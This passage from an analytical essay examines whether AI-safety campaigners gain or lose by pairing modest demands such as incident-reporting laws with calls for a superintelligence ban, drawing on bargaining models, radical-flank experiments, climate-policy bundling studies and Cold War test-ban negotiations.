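Whether the same package passes with the same moderates depends on whose votes the moderates need. An advocate who says a ban would attract new supporters and one who says it would drive away existing supporters may both be right, but about different legislatures.

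Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding an issue can create or enlarge a "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy it. He also warned that complexity, transaction costs and unforeseen connections between the issues could make such calculations unreliable. The two tables simply add the value of the law to the value of the pledge, which assumes that no such connections exist. A legislator who thinks the pledge would turn routine incident reports into evidence for a ban would not value the package that way.

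For federal law in the United States, the second table seems the better guide, at least for now. Leicht observes that support for drastic action on AI comes from the left and right edges of Congress, while most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, including those of many moderates. He adds that earlier causes that united Sanders with the Republican senator Josh Hawley, such as caps on credit-card interest, made little progress in Congress. These are only a few examples, and AI frightens voters in a way that credit cards don't, but a package that appeals to both edges would still need moderate votes.

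Parties link issues to pressure each other as well as to trade. Tollison and Willett thought most well-known cases of their time were attempts by governments to extend bargaining or veto power from one area into others. Ban supporters who hold the deciding votes on a reporting bill could do the same by refusing to pass it without the pledge. The threat works only if the moderates believe the ban supporters would let the bill fail.

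Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, also considered that countries can stay out of an agreement altogether. Linking issues may bring more countries into cooperation on a public good, where each is tempted to rely on the others to provide it. But they point out that it may also reduce the number that cooperate on the other issue. Suppose forty countries would share AI incident reports. If they made membership depend on accepting a ban on superintelligence, the ban might gain a few signatures from countries that want the reports, but the reporting scheme might lose half its members.

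#### When half a package is worse than none

Decoupling works for a reporting law because the law is useful by itself, but it may not work for a domestic pause. Leicht argues that if only the United States paused, computing power, capital and talent would move to countries where democratic publics have less say over them. This is why most advocates of a pause want a treaty. Leicht expects a coalition in Congress to pass the domestic half before an election, claim the credit and put off the treaty. Even if this forecast is wrong, campaigners who demand a national pause and a worldwide agreement together run the risk that legislators will grant only the pause, which its own supporters think would be useless or harmful alone.

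A conditional package guards against this, since the pause would begin only when other countries accepted one too. Whether they would accept depends on what each expects the others to do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in his own name, imagines a race between two countries. For either country, the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A government that expects its rival to race has reason to race as well, but it has no such reason if it expects the rival to hold back, because racing would then raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

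In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so without enforcement neither can rely much on the other's promise to stop. Carlsmith's game has two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both hold back, and a credible offer of "we will if you will" could move the players from the first to the second. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger would race anyway. The offer would not produce a pause in that case, but it would keep the country making it from pausing alone.

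### The fear of a first step

Opponents often treat a modest measure as the start of something larger, and some advocates have given them grounds. In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) recommended that AI campaigners learn from people who block housing in England. Those people ask for affordable homes, attractive buildings and protection for wildlife, and rarely say they oppose houses. If the conditions stop a development, the developer seems to be at fault. Clare suggested asking for safety audits, ethics reviews and compensation for workers who lose their jobs to automation. He wanted AI progress to continue safely, but admitted that companies might find the requirements hard to meet.

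Elmore was blunter about delay. She noted that American agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment, and welcomed the prospect of AI development taking a few years longer. A lobbyist who read either argument could reasonably suspect that audits were also meant to slow AI development.

A short formula shows when the suspicion matters. Suppose a modest measure would cost companies *c*, a sweeping rule would cost them *C*, and a political fight over the modest measure would cost them *k*. Let *q* be the amount by which passing the modest measure raises the chance of the sweeping rule. If a fight is sure to stop the modest measure, companies will resist it when *c* + *qC* is greater than *k*.

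Suppose *c* = 2, *C* = 100 and *k* = 5. If companies think a reporting law raises the chance of a ban by one percentage point, they expect it to cost them 2 + 1 = 3. Fighting it would cost 5, so they accept it. If they think it raises the chance by five points, the expected cost is 2 + 5 = 7, and they fight. At three points, the two costs are equal. A campaign that publicly calls the law a first step could therefore lead companies to spend money fighting a bill they would otherwise tolerate, even if its text stays the same.

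The threshold shifts with the circumstances:

- If a fight has only an even chance of success, companies resist when half of *c* + *qC* exceeds 5, so the switch comes at eight points rather than three. Weak opponents put up with more ambition.
- If *k* is 1, because a well-funded political group already has staff and advertising in place, companies fight even when *q* is zero. The sweeping demand has then caused no backlash.
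- A firm far from the frontier might lose only 20 from a ban on superintelligence. At five points its expected cost is 3, and it stays out of the fight while its larger rivals join. A first step towards a narrow ban may split the industry in a way that a first step towards a general halt would not.

Advocates who prefer openness can reasonably reply that opponents will estimate *q* for themselves, whatever the campaign says. A lobbyist can look up who founded a group and which petitions its founders have signed. Suppose companies would estimate four points if the campaign stayed silent and five if it stated its aim openly. They would fight in both cases, so silence would gain the campaign nothing. Silence protects the bill only when it keeps the estimate under three points and candour would push it over. That might well be the case for a consumer group with no history in AI, but it can hardly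 be so for the Future of Life Institute.

Campaigners can influence *q*. Leicht, for example, proposes a staged programme. Governments would first require transparency, safety reports and protection for whistleblowers. They would then build a market of independent assessors and use the assessors' findings to design narrow fixes for specific failures. Leicht announces at the start that more rules may follow, but these would depend on evidence and exclude a halt. A company that trusted the plan could therefore estimate *q* as close to zero, though many safety advocates would consider ruling out a halt the plan's main defect.

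#### When the modest measure is a substitute

So far *q* has been positive, meaning that the modest law makes a ban more likely. But *q* could be negative if a working reporting system calms the public or lets legislators say that they have dealt with AI. If *q* is minus three percentage points, the law in the example costs companies 2 − 3 = −1, so they gain from it and ought to support it.

Elmore's account of inside and outside pressure relies on this. She used "inside pressure" to mean work within the system, such as advising companies or drafting policy, and "outside pressure" to mean protests and public campaigns. In her example from farming, the Humane League negotiates welfare commitments with meat producers but also protests against them, while the more radical Direct Action Everywhere breaks into farms at night to film conditions. She argued that companies are more willing to make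 commitments when refusing looks worse.

The first-step argument and the outside-pressure argument can both hold in the same model, though they are often presented as opposites. In both, radicals increase the threat to companies. The arguments differ in whether companies see the modest measure as a step towards a ban or as a way to avoid one. Campaigners who stage their demands tell companies that it is a step towards a ban. When moderates and radicals divide the labour, the moderates can offer the measure as a way to avoid a ban, provided that companies believe the radicals would lose support once the law passed. If the radicals would campaign as strongly as before, accepting the law would not reduce the pressure on companies.

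As a result, moderates must suggest to companies that the reporting law will satisfy people and to their own allies who want a ban that it won't, even though each group can read what they tell the other.

### Candour and credibility

Leahy and Gabe see the issue as partly moral. They argue that people who hide their beliefs in a way that predictably misleads others are lying, even if everything they say is true. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's commitment to hold back a model that proves too dangerous until its safeguards are adequate. They wrote that many safety advocates praised these policies in public while privately believing that a saner world would stop altogether. They named Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had called openly for a halt, as the clearest exceptions.

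They also complained that moderates were using them for contrast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had presented a moratorium as the extreme position beside his company's policy. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that promoted such policies, described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe said that companies then used this framing against them. If so, the contrast effect was real but worked against their aims, because the call for a halt made voluntary commitments look sensible without advancing the halt itself.

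Readers of the post objected to the word "lying". One gave the example of someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because a $15 minimum can pass. That person deceives nobody unless she denies wanting $20. Another reader asked whether most people at the organisations believed in a halt at all. If they didn't, Leahy and Gabe were mistaking disagreement for concealment, and more candour would not produce the statement they wanted.

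The distinction also matters for legislators. Some advocates of a modest measure want only that measure, others want more and say so when asked, and a third group, the only one that risks exposure, conceals that it wants more.

Suppose a legislator's trust is worth 10 to an advocate. If she says openly that she wants a ban, it drops to 7. If she hides her view and the legislator finds out, it drops to 1. She loses 3 by being open, and her expected loss from hiding her view is 9 multiplied by the chance of discovery, so hiding it is better only while that chance is below one in three. If the chance of discovery is 10% each year, the cumulative chance passes one in three in the fourth year. Hiding a belief might therefore work for a single bill, but it is a poor strategy for a career in policy, especially for someone whose old forum posts make discovery more likely.

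Leahy and Gabe's strongest point is that each advocate's silence makes it harder for others to speak. Suppose an advocate loses 3 by speaking candidly alone but only 1 if many of her colleagues speak too, and a 20% chance of discovery makes the loss from concealing her views 1.8. She then does better to speak only if many colleagues do too. A movement could therefore stay silent for years though most of its members would prefer that everyone spoke, just as Carlsmith's two countries could race though both would rather stop. Open letters are one way out, because they let people state their views at the same time.

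#### The case for working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a different defence of moderates in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He argued that moderates spend their time persuading people who know the subject, such as staff at AI companies, and have to answer informed objections. Radicals address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they must first get. He thought people who do this often become sloppy and disconnected from reality. He also called radical activism promising, and said this advantage was not a strong reason to think moderates were right.

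One commenter suspected Shlegeris of focusing on a knowledgeable audience because it was easier to engage, when it might not be the audience that matters. Others pointed out that friendship with company staff also affects judgement, since it is hard to see likeable people as doing harm. A volunteer for PauseAI said that the stereotype didn't fit him or most activists he knew. He described a recent campaign about Google DeepMind's testing commitments whose organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel, but he admitted he had trouble getting staff at frontier laboratories into a real two-way conversation. Shlegeris conceded that he had mostly conflated being a moderate with working with AI companies.

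His argument is mainly relevant to whether the demands are any good, and has little bearing on how a legislator would respond to a letter containing two demands. If he is right, a movement needs people who keep talking to engineers, which is easier if their own organisation isn't picketing the engineers' offices.

#### A pause with a trigger

Some advocates think that demanding a conditional pause would ease the dispute. This is a single measure with a trigger, not a conditional package. Development continues until tests show that a system has reached a dangerous level of ability, then stops until the developer can show that it is safe to continue. Supporters argue that almost anyone can accept the principle of not building a system known to be very dangerous, and that nobody has to give up work already under way.

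A law that halts development only if a system reaches a set trigger can also attract people who disagree about the danger. Suppose a halt would cause a loss of 20 units. A legislator who thinks there is a 5% chance of any system reaching the trigger expects the law to cause a loss of 1. A campaigner who puts the chance at 80% expects a halt. They can vote for the same text because each expects the tests to prove the other wrong. An unconditional pause would impose the full loss of 20 at once, and the legislator would need to share the campaigner's fears before accepting it.

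Carlsmith also favours "building the brakes", which means developing the ability to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows the need. He prefers rules that apply afresh at each level of capability and that developers can realistically meet. He thinks a regime with no plan for letting development resume is less likely to be adopted, and he counts backlash and polarisation among the risks of badly executed restraint.

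The objection is that laws take months or years to come into force and treaties take longer, so a government that waits for the tests to fail may still be drafting its restrictions when they do. An advocate can answer by setting the trigger early, with a margin for error. But the earlier the trigger, the more likely the legislator thinks a halt is, until the proposal amounts to a pause. If she puts the chance of a halt at 50%, her expected loss is 10 rather than 1.

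Clare's critics made a similar complaint about his strict regulations. They argued that if nobody knows how to prove an advanced model is safe, a law that demands proof bans the model, and anyone who reads the law will see this even if it is called a safety standard. In another reply, a critic disputed Clare's political judgment as well as his labels, arguing that campaigners against nuclear power had done well by opposing the technology itself.

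A pause supporter questioned the goal instead. He thought the main benefit of calling for a pause was that it would stigmatize the AI industry and so reduce its funding, recruitment and prestige. He saw regulation as a secondary benefit, weaker and slower to arrive. On this view, a defeated bill could still be a success if the campaign for it made working on frontier AI less respectable.

Elmore's division between inside and outside work partly resolves the dispute over honesty, because people who want a ban and people who want audits can each say so. Only an inside worker who privately wants a ban has to conceal it. A sceptic in the same forum debate accepted that such partnerships had worked for other causes, but thought they needed a policy simple enough to survive public pressure. He feared that companies under that pressure would focus on safety work that looked good and neglect technical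 work that was harder to explain.

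## Experiments on large requests, radical groups and policy packages

The bargaining models do not establish whether a sweeping demand makes the people who hear it more or less supportive. Researchers have studied similar reactions to charity requests, protest movements and climate policy for decades. Almost none of them studied legislators, and experiments on AI policy are much more recent.

### Asking for a large favour first

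In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues published experiments on what they called the door-in-the-face technique. A researcher asked students on campus to spend two hours taking a group of juvenile delinquents to the zoo, and about one in six agreed. He asked other students first for a much larger favour, counselling young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. After they refused, he asked about the zoo, and half of them agreed. Cialdini argued that people feel bound to return a concession, so the students felt they should give way when the researcher reduced his request.

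In one of two other conditions that are more relevant to AI campaigns, the researcher described both favours together and asked the student to do either. Six of 24 students agreed to the zoo trip, compared with four of the 24 who heard only about the zoo. This condition is the closest to a shared platform, and it produced little or none of the effect.

In the other, one person asked for the large favour and a different person asked for the small one. Only about one student in ten agreed to the small request, compared with about a third of those who heard it alone and more than half of those who heard both requests from the same person. If politics works the same way, a group that asks only for incident reporting gains nothing from this effect when a legislator rejects another group's proposed ban, because the moderate group has made no concession.

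The main result of the zoo experiment has been replicated, unlike many later findings in social psychology. *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, by Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, reports a repeat of the study in Germany. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes this replication as successful, with compliance about as high as in 1975. It is the only replication of the experiment that the atlas lists. In SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, the replicators cautiously concluded that at least some classical findings may last over time and across cultures.

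Reviews of the wider literature suggest that the technique is fragile. Daniel O'Keefe and Scott Hale's 1998 meta-analysis found that it works better when the same person makes both requests, both requests benefit the same cause and little time passes between them. According to the University at Buffalo (2012), a later meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that the technique gets people to agree to the smaller request but is far less successful at getting them to give money. Similarly, a campaign might persuade a senator to endorse incident reporting in a meeting but not to vote for it.

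Even a strong effect would not transfer easily to a letter that asks for both a reporting law and a ban. The technique depends on the requester retreating to a smaller request after a larger one is refused, but the letter makes both demands at once. The students were also giving up their own time to someone standing in front of them, and agreeing to two hours at the zoo was an easy way to stop feeling mean. A legislator is deciding about costs that fall on other people, has weeks to think about it, and will hear from the companies that would pay. Agreeing to the reporting law would not settle the matter either, because campaigners who want a ban would still want one.

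Campaigners could copy the technique more closely by asking for a ban, losing the vote, and then dropping that demand and proposing a reporting bill. Legislators would have to believe that the campaigners had given up on the ban, and an organisation with a public petition for a prohibition, such as the Future of Life Institute, would find it difficult to convince them.

### Donations to civil rights groups

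The term "radical flank effect" comes from research on funding. Haines (1984) studied the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. He found that donations to moderate organisations grew as other parts of the movement became more radical, and argued that foundations, companies and other donors were backing the moderates as an alternative to the radicals. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes a similar effect in the climate movement, where the radical tactics of Just Stop Oil, a British group known for blocking roads, can raise support for moderate groups such as Friends of the Earth.

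Haines could not establish that radical organisations caused the rise in gifts to moderate groups. Riots alarmed donors and also drew attention to the conditions that moderates were trying to change, so gifts might have risen without those organisations. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, add that causation can also run the other way. A radical group may escalate as a last resort when it sees a moderate rival winning attention and support, and the escalation then looks like the cause of the moderates' success.

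Donations are also easier to win than laws. A foundation can fund a moderate organisation without winning a majority vote. Calls for a ban on superintelligence could well bring more grants to think tanks that work on incident reporting, but a state legislature could still vote down a reporting bill.

### Radical tactics and radical agendas

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments to address the problem of causation. In each, participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's agenda and its tactics separately, which earlier work had not done.

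The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants, split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents. The moderate agenda was better conditions on factory farms and less meat eating. The radical agenda was a complete end to eating animals or using animal products. Activists with moderate tactics held marches and teach-ins. Those with radical tactics blocked traffic, doused streets and delivery trucks with the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals, and in some cases advocated violence.

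The preregistered second experiment had 1,656 participants and concerned the climate. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil-fuel use within one year. Its radical activists damaged the property of fossil-fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

The average support for the second, moderate group was as follows.

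| What the first group was like | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates in both experiments. Averaged over the two agendas, the gain was 0.24 points on the shorter scale and 3.8 points on the longer one. Both gains are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. A radical agenda had no statistically significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. It led participants to identify more with the moderate group in the first experiment, but not in the second, larger one.

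This paper is evidence that a radical group's stone-throwing helps moderates, though campaigners sometimes cite it as proof that asking for more does. Most AI campaigners demand a great deal but behave lawfully. PauseAI, for instance, keeps its protests legal and avoids disruption. The relevant comparison for such a group is between the first two rows of the table, where the tactics stay peaceful and only the agenda changes. In both experiments, support for the moderates was slightly higher when the other group had a radical agenda, by 0.22 and 1.75 points. If the four groups of participants in the climate experiment were about equal in size, the margin of error on the second figure is nearly 4 points either way. A peaceful group's sweeping demand might therefore have helped or hurt the moderates slightly, but it is unlikely to have reduced their support by much more than 2 points in 100.

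One reason to be careful with the null result on agendas is that the agendas differed less sharply than the tactics did. In the climate experiment, participants rated stone-throwing and property damage 46 points more radical than peaceful marches, but rated the one-year deadline only 26 points more radical than the 15-year phase-out. A starker agenda might have had more effect. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges groups by what they do because anyone can write a mission statement. Legislators may well judge groups differently, since reading legislative proposals is a large part of their job.

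In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda reduced average support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the fall that radical tactics caused (from 3.94 to 2.99). Support for the moderate group barely changed. An organisation that made both modest and sweeping demands would suffer the loss of support itself. The experiment didn't test exactly this, because the radical group never asked for better farm conditions as well, and a group that asked for both might have lost less. Still, the result is probably the best experimental reason to prefer having separate groups make the two kinds of demand.

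The design of the experiments probably favoured the moderates. Participants read about the two groups a few minutes apart, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge makes a contrast more likely. Someone who hears about the second group weeks later may remember only that such activists throw stones. Nobody in the experiments tried to link the two groups, as a movement's opponents would. On the other hand, the moderates did not distance themselves from the radicals, and doing so might have helped them further. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* advises radical and moderate groups to emphasise the messages they share, but that could make it easier for opponents to treat them as one group.

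Republicans liked the moderate groups less than Democrats did, but other groups' radical tactics changed both parties' views of them in much the same way. The radical tactics also did not measurably reduce participants' backing for the wider cause, such as their willingness to eat less meat or their support for climate policy.

Other researchers found a less consistent pattern. In *The Radical Flank*, 485 participants in Britain read a fake newspaper article about a protest against a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and 455 in the United States read one about a protest against fracking. The radicals helped the moderates only in the catering study. In the fracking study, people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly than others to the choice of tactics.

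The radicals' strength may matter too. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper whose examples include Hamas and the Industrial Workers of the World, argues that weak radical groups make a movement's centre look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and provoke a backlash. It relies on historical cases, most of them far more violent than any AI campaign. If this holds for AI, a proposed ban that only a few activists wanted would have helped moderates more than one that a senator has put into a bill.

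### Roadblocks and the activist's dilemma

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the campaign (*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, 2024). Over just two weeks, people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and to support it more.

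This was a real protest that caused traffic jams, so it is more realistic than an experiment in which people read text on a screen. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to hear about Just Stop Oil. The United Nations held its annual climate summit in the same month, and someone who started following climate news because of the summit could have learned about both organisations at once.

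Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *The Activist's Dilemma*. In their first experiment, participants read about a fictional animal rights group called Free the Vulnerable. Average support was 3.07 when its members marched peacefully and about 2.6 when they did something illegal, such as breaking into an animal testing facility. Support fell similarly in experiments on Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, even among people who might have been expected to sympathise. The dilemma is that the tactics that win publicity also lose support. Many activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought these would win public support.

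Both findings can be true because the researchers asked about different organisations. Feinberg and colleagues asked mainly about the movement whose members had broken the law, while Ostarek and colleagues asked about Friends of the Earth, whose members had not blocked anything. Simpson and colleagues found both effects in one experiment, where radical tactics lowered support for the radical group by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24.

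Effects on the cause are separate from effects on either organisation. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier version of the work by Feinberg and colleagues, describes a loss of support for the cause, but most of its measures concern the movement, and the clearest sign of damage to a cause comes from the anti-Trump experiment. More recent climate research has mostly found no such damage. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about protesters who either held placards at a rally or blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme tactics turned people against the activists, but Nylund found no evidence that they reduced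 support for the wider movement or for climate action. CECE's *How Effective are Climate Protests at Swaying Policy* (2023) summarises research by Dana Fisher, Oscar Berglund and Colin Davis with similar findings.

If AI follows the climate pattern, voters could come to dislike the people calling for a ban and still want companies to report incidents. But AI may not follow it, because most people had settled views on climate change long before protesters blocked the M25, whereas many voters are still forming their first opinions about AI regulation and may judge it partly by who is asking for it.

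### Climate policy with something added

Experiments on policy packages match the case of a shared platform more closely, because participants judge demands rather than protesters' behaviour. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) tested the strategy behind the Green New Deal, a proposal by American progressives to join climate measures to economic and social reforms. They surveyed 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019. Each participant saw three pairs of randomly generated climate packages and picked the better one from each pair. A second round of three pairs varied the climate measures themselves.

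Almost every social or economic addition made people more likely to choose a package. The gain was 12 percentage points for a job guarantee, 11 for affordable housing, 10 for unionised clean-energy jobs, 9 for a $15 minimum wage, 8 for free college tuition, 7 for government health insurance and 6 for retraining fossil-fuel workers. Health insurance and free tuition attracted Democrats but deterred Republicans, who were indifferent to affordable housing and the minimum wage. Cost mattered more than any of these additions. A package that raised household energy bills by $55 a month was 21 points less popular than one that raised them by $10.

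Participants had to choose one package from each pair, so even a person who opposed all climate policy picked something. These figures therefore show which packages people prefer to others, but they can't show how many people would prefer a package to no law at all. They also don't show that anyone liked a carbon tax more because it came with housing, since participants may just have liked the housing.

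The additions were also mostly benefits. Voters might want a job guarantee for its own sake, as they might some parts of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, such as the testing of chatbots, which addresses parents' worries. A ban on superintelligence would protect people from a danger that many of them doubt. Two measures from the second round are better comparisons for a ban because they would have ended something. Shutting down coal plants by 2030 raised support for a package by 9 points among Democrats and lowered it by about as much among Republicans. Eliminating petrol-powered cars lowered support in both parties.

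Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, got a more discouraging result with a simpler design. In 2021 they asked 2,521 American adults to rate four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a requirement for mostly carbon-free electricity. One group rated the policies alone. The other groups rated them paired with a second policy on economic redistribution, infrastructure or social justice, or with a pause on new environmental regulations. The researchers did not mention parties or sponsors.

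None of the added policies raised support. Redistribution and infrastructure made no significant difference. Social justice policies, such as a commission to monitor effects on marginalised communities, lowered average support by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pause on regulations lowered it by 0.08. Answers on that scale were a third of a point apart, so a fall of 0.08 is equivalent to about a quarter of participants moving down one step, say from "slightly support" to "slightly oppose".

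In both cases the additions reduced support on one side without increasing it on the other. Conservatives rated the social justice packages lower, and liberals did not rate them higher. Liberals disliked the pause on regulations, which the researchers had included to please conservatives, and even people who called themselves "somewhat conservative" liked the combination less than the climate policies alone. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to the part of a package they dislike than to the part they like. If that is right, a reporting law tied to a ban would lose more support among people who oppose the ban than it would gain among people who want one.

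The two studies overlap only on economic policy, where Bergquist and colleagues found clear gains and Marshall and colleagues found none. The studies tested different economic policies, and one asked people to choose between two packages while the other asked them to rate one. For a campaign with a single bill, rating is probably closer to the real decision, because legislators usually vote on one text at a time and can reject it.

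Marshall and colleagues also warn against concluding that nobody should combine policies. Legislators often combine them to win particular colleagues' votes, whatever the public thinks. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 joined large investments in clean energy to provisions for oil and gas producers, which helped to secure Senator Joe Manchin's vote. This is the kind of issue linkage that helped in the bargaining models, and a public survey would not measure it.

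Survey experiments also miss how opinion changes once opponents start criticizing a proposal. Abel Gustafson and colleagues (2019), in *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, compared surveys of American voters taken a few months apart. In December 2018, when most people had heard nothing about the plan, 64% of Republicans supported it after reading a short description. By April 2019 only 44% did, and support was lowest among Republicans who had heard the most about it. An experiment run in December would have found the package popular. Testing the Sanders–Casar bill on people who have not yet heard the case against it may likewise reveal little about backlash.

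### How closely the studies match AI campaigns

None of these researchers tested a staged demand, and none of them measured a legislator's vote.

| Study | Closest form of coupling | Outcome measured | How far it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cialdini and colleagues; Genschow and colleagues | None; closest to a campaign that drops a ban after losing | Agreement to a small personal favour | Very little, because campaigns that combine demands do not retreat from either |
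| Haines | Division of labour | Donations to moderate organisations | To fundraising more than to laws, and alarm may explain the result |
| Simpson and colleagues | Division of labour | Public support for a moderate group and for its radical neighbour | Fairly well for public opinion, provided that readers use the result on agendas and not the one on tactics |
| *The Radical Flank* | Division of labour | Public support for moderates and radicals | Only to disruptive protest |
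| Ostarek and colleagues | Division of labour | Support for Friends of the Earth | Only to disruptive protest, and without random assignment |
| Feinberg and colleagues; Nylund and colleagues | None; they varied one group's tactics | Support for the protesters, their movement and, in part, their cause | Little for lawful campaigns |
| Bergquist and colleagues | Conditional package, since participants judged each package whole | Choice between two packages | Moderately for platforms that offer voters benefits; for a ban, the results on coal and cars are the better guide |
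| Marshall and colleagues | Conditional package, for the same reason | Rating of a package against the climate policy alone | Fairly well for a single bill, though no addition was a ban |
| Gustafson and colleagues | Shared platform | Change in support by party over several months | Mainly as a warning about early polls |

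## Arms control talks that tied small steps to general disarmament

Cold War governments spent decades deciding whether to accept packages of demands, and American officials recorded why they tied one demand to another. Most of the offers were conditional packages, and the larger demand was usually general disarmament, which would have abolished almost all weapons and armed forces.

An early package failed because the two sides disagreed about the order of its parts. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first. Neither side would act first, and in 1949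 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) notes that Soviet negotiators still complained in 1955 of traces of the Baruch Plan in Western proposals, because each stage of disarmament had to wait for a report from inspectors.

### A test ban inside a package, 1955–57

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union became the first great power to propose a nuclear test ban. The ban was one item in a plan for comprehensive disarmament, which also accepted Western figures for army sizes and the Western timing for giving up nuclear weapons. Jules Moch, the French delegate, said the plan looked "too good to be true". That September the American delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on everything his government had proposed before the summer, because Washington was reviewing its policy. The review lasted until November 1956,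 and the test ban was delayed with the rest of the plan.

By then the Soviet negotiators had changed their approach. In March 1956 Andrei Gromyko blamed the lack of agreement on linking conventional and atomic disarmament. He proposed that governments stop testing hydrogen bombs whatever happened in the wider talks, and saw no need for inspectors. The Eisenhower administration answered that a test ban made sense only within a larger agreement, and that scientists did not yet know how to verify a ban.

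Officials in Washington had different reasons for wanting the link. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* (1957) records several of them from one meeting, held during a break in the five-country talks in London. Stassen, also President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, wanted to tie a pause in testing to a "cut-off", an end to producing uranium and plutonium for weapons. He worried about France, which expected to be ready to test a bomb within two years, and about West Germany, which he thought would follow. He doubted that such countries would give up the bomb for a pause alone. This reason looks sincere, since each measure would have made the other more useful.

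Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed ending tests at all. He thought scientists would gradually leave the American weapons laboratories, while the Soviet Union could break the agreement and pull ahead. An official with his views had little reason to mind if a package failed. Another participant, Abbott Washburn of the US Information Agency, predicted that after a successful one-year pause the public pressure against resuming tests would be "tremendous". AI companies may similarly fear a reporting law as a first step.

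The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said he hoped that soluble problems "would not be tied up with those which were less tractable", by which he meant troop numbers. Stassen agreed and said he had been warning his French and British colleagues that attempting too much would end in failure.

Yet at the end of May he offered the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, a ten-month halt to testing with a large condition. *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee* (Stassen, 1957) called the halt "inseparable" from the cut-off. Stassen postponed the cut-off to April 1959 to make it easier to accept, but the Soviet Union had the smaller stockpile, so any cut-off would have fixed it in second place.

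America's allies made it harder to drop parts of the package. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, Stassen (1957) had to defend showing Zorin the paper after members of the French and British delegations complained that the Soviet Union would use it for propaganda. The French foreign minister insisted that the four Western powers consult fully before making any proposal. In July the four powers discussed opening part of Europe to inspection to guard against surprise attack, and decided to raise the idea only as an inseparable part of the whole package.

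In June the Soviet Union dropped its objection to inspectors and proposed a two- or three-year halt to testing, with inspection posts on its own territory, though Zorin wanted the West to accept the halt in principle before anyone discussed the details. This removed one of the Western governments' two arguments against a separate ban, but they still insisted on tying a ban to other disarmament measures.

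Their final offer, on 29 August 1957, had the title "Proposals for Partial Measures of Disarmament". Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1957), which the secretary of the National Security Council circulated in Washington, reproduces it in full. The offer included:

- limits of 2.5 million on American and Soviet forces, and 750,000 on British and French ones
- storage of some existing arms under international supervision
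- a cut-off in the production of weapons material
- a twelve-month halt to testing
- inspection from the air and on the ground against surprise attack
- a study of how to keep objects in outer space peaceful

The last section stated that these provisions were "inseparable". In addition, the halt to testing would continue for a second year only if all parties were satisfied with progress on inspecting the cut-off, and after two years any of them could test again unless the cut-off was in force.

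The London talks ended on 6 September without agreement. Three days earlier the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, had cabled that Soviet leaders thought the package favoured the West so heavily that their refusal would not be a fair test of whether they wanted an agreement. He believed they did want a first step.

Both friendly governments and the Soviet bloc criticised the inseparability clause at the United Nations that autumn. India proposed a standalone, inspected suspension of tests. The United States defeated India's resolution by 34 votes to 24, with 20 abstentions, but no African country and only four Asian countries voted with the United States. In the report that Lay circulated, Stassen treated this lack of support as a serious loss because he thought Asia and Africa might decide the competition with the Soviet Union.

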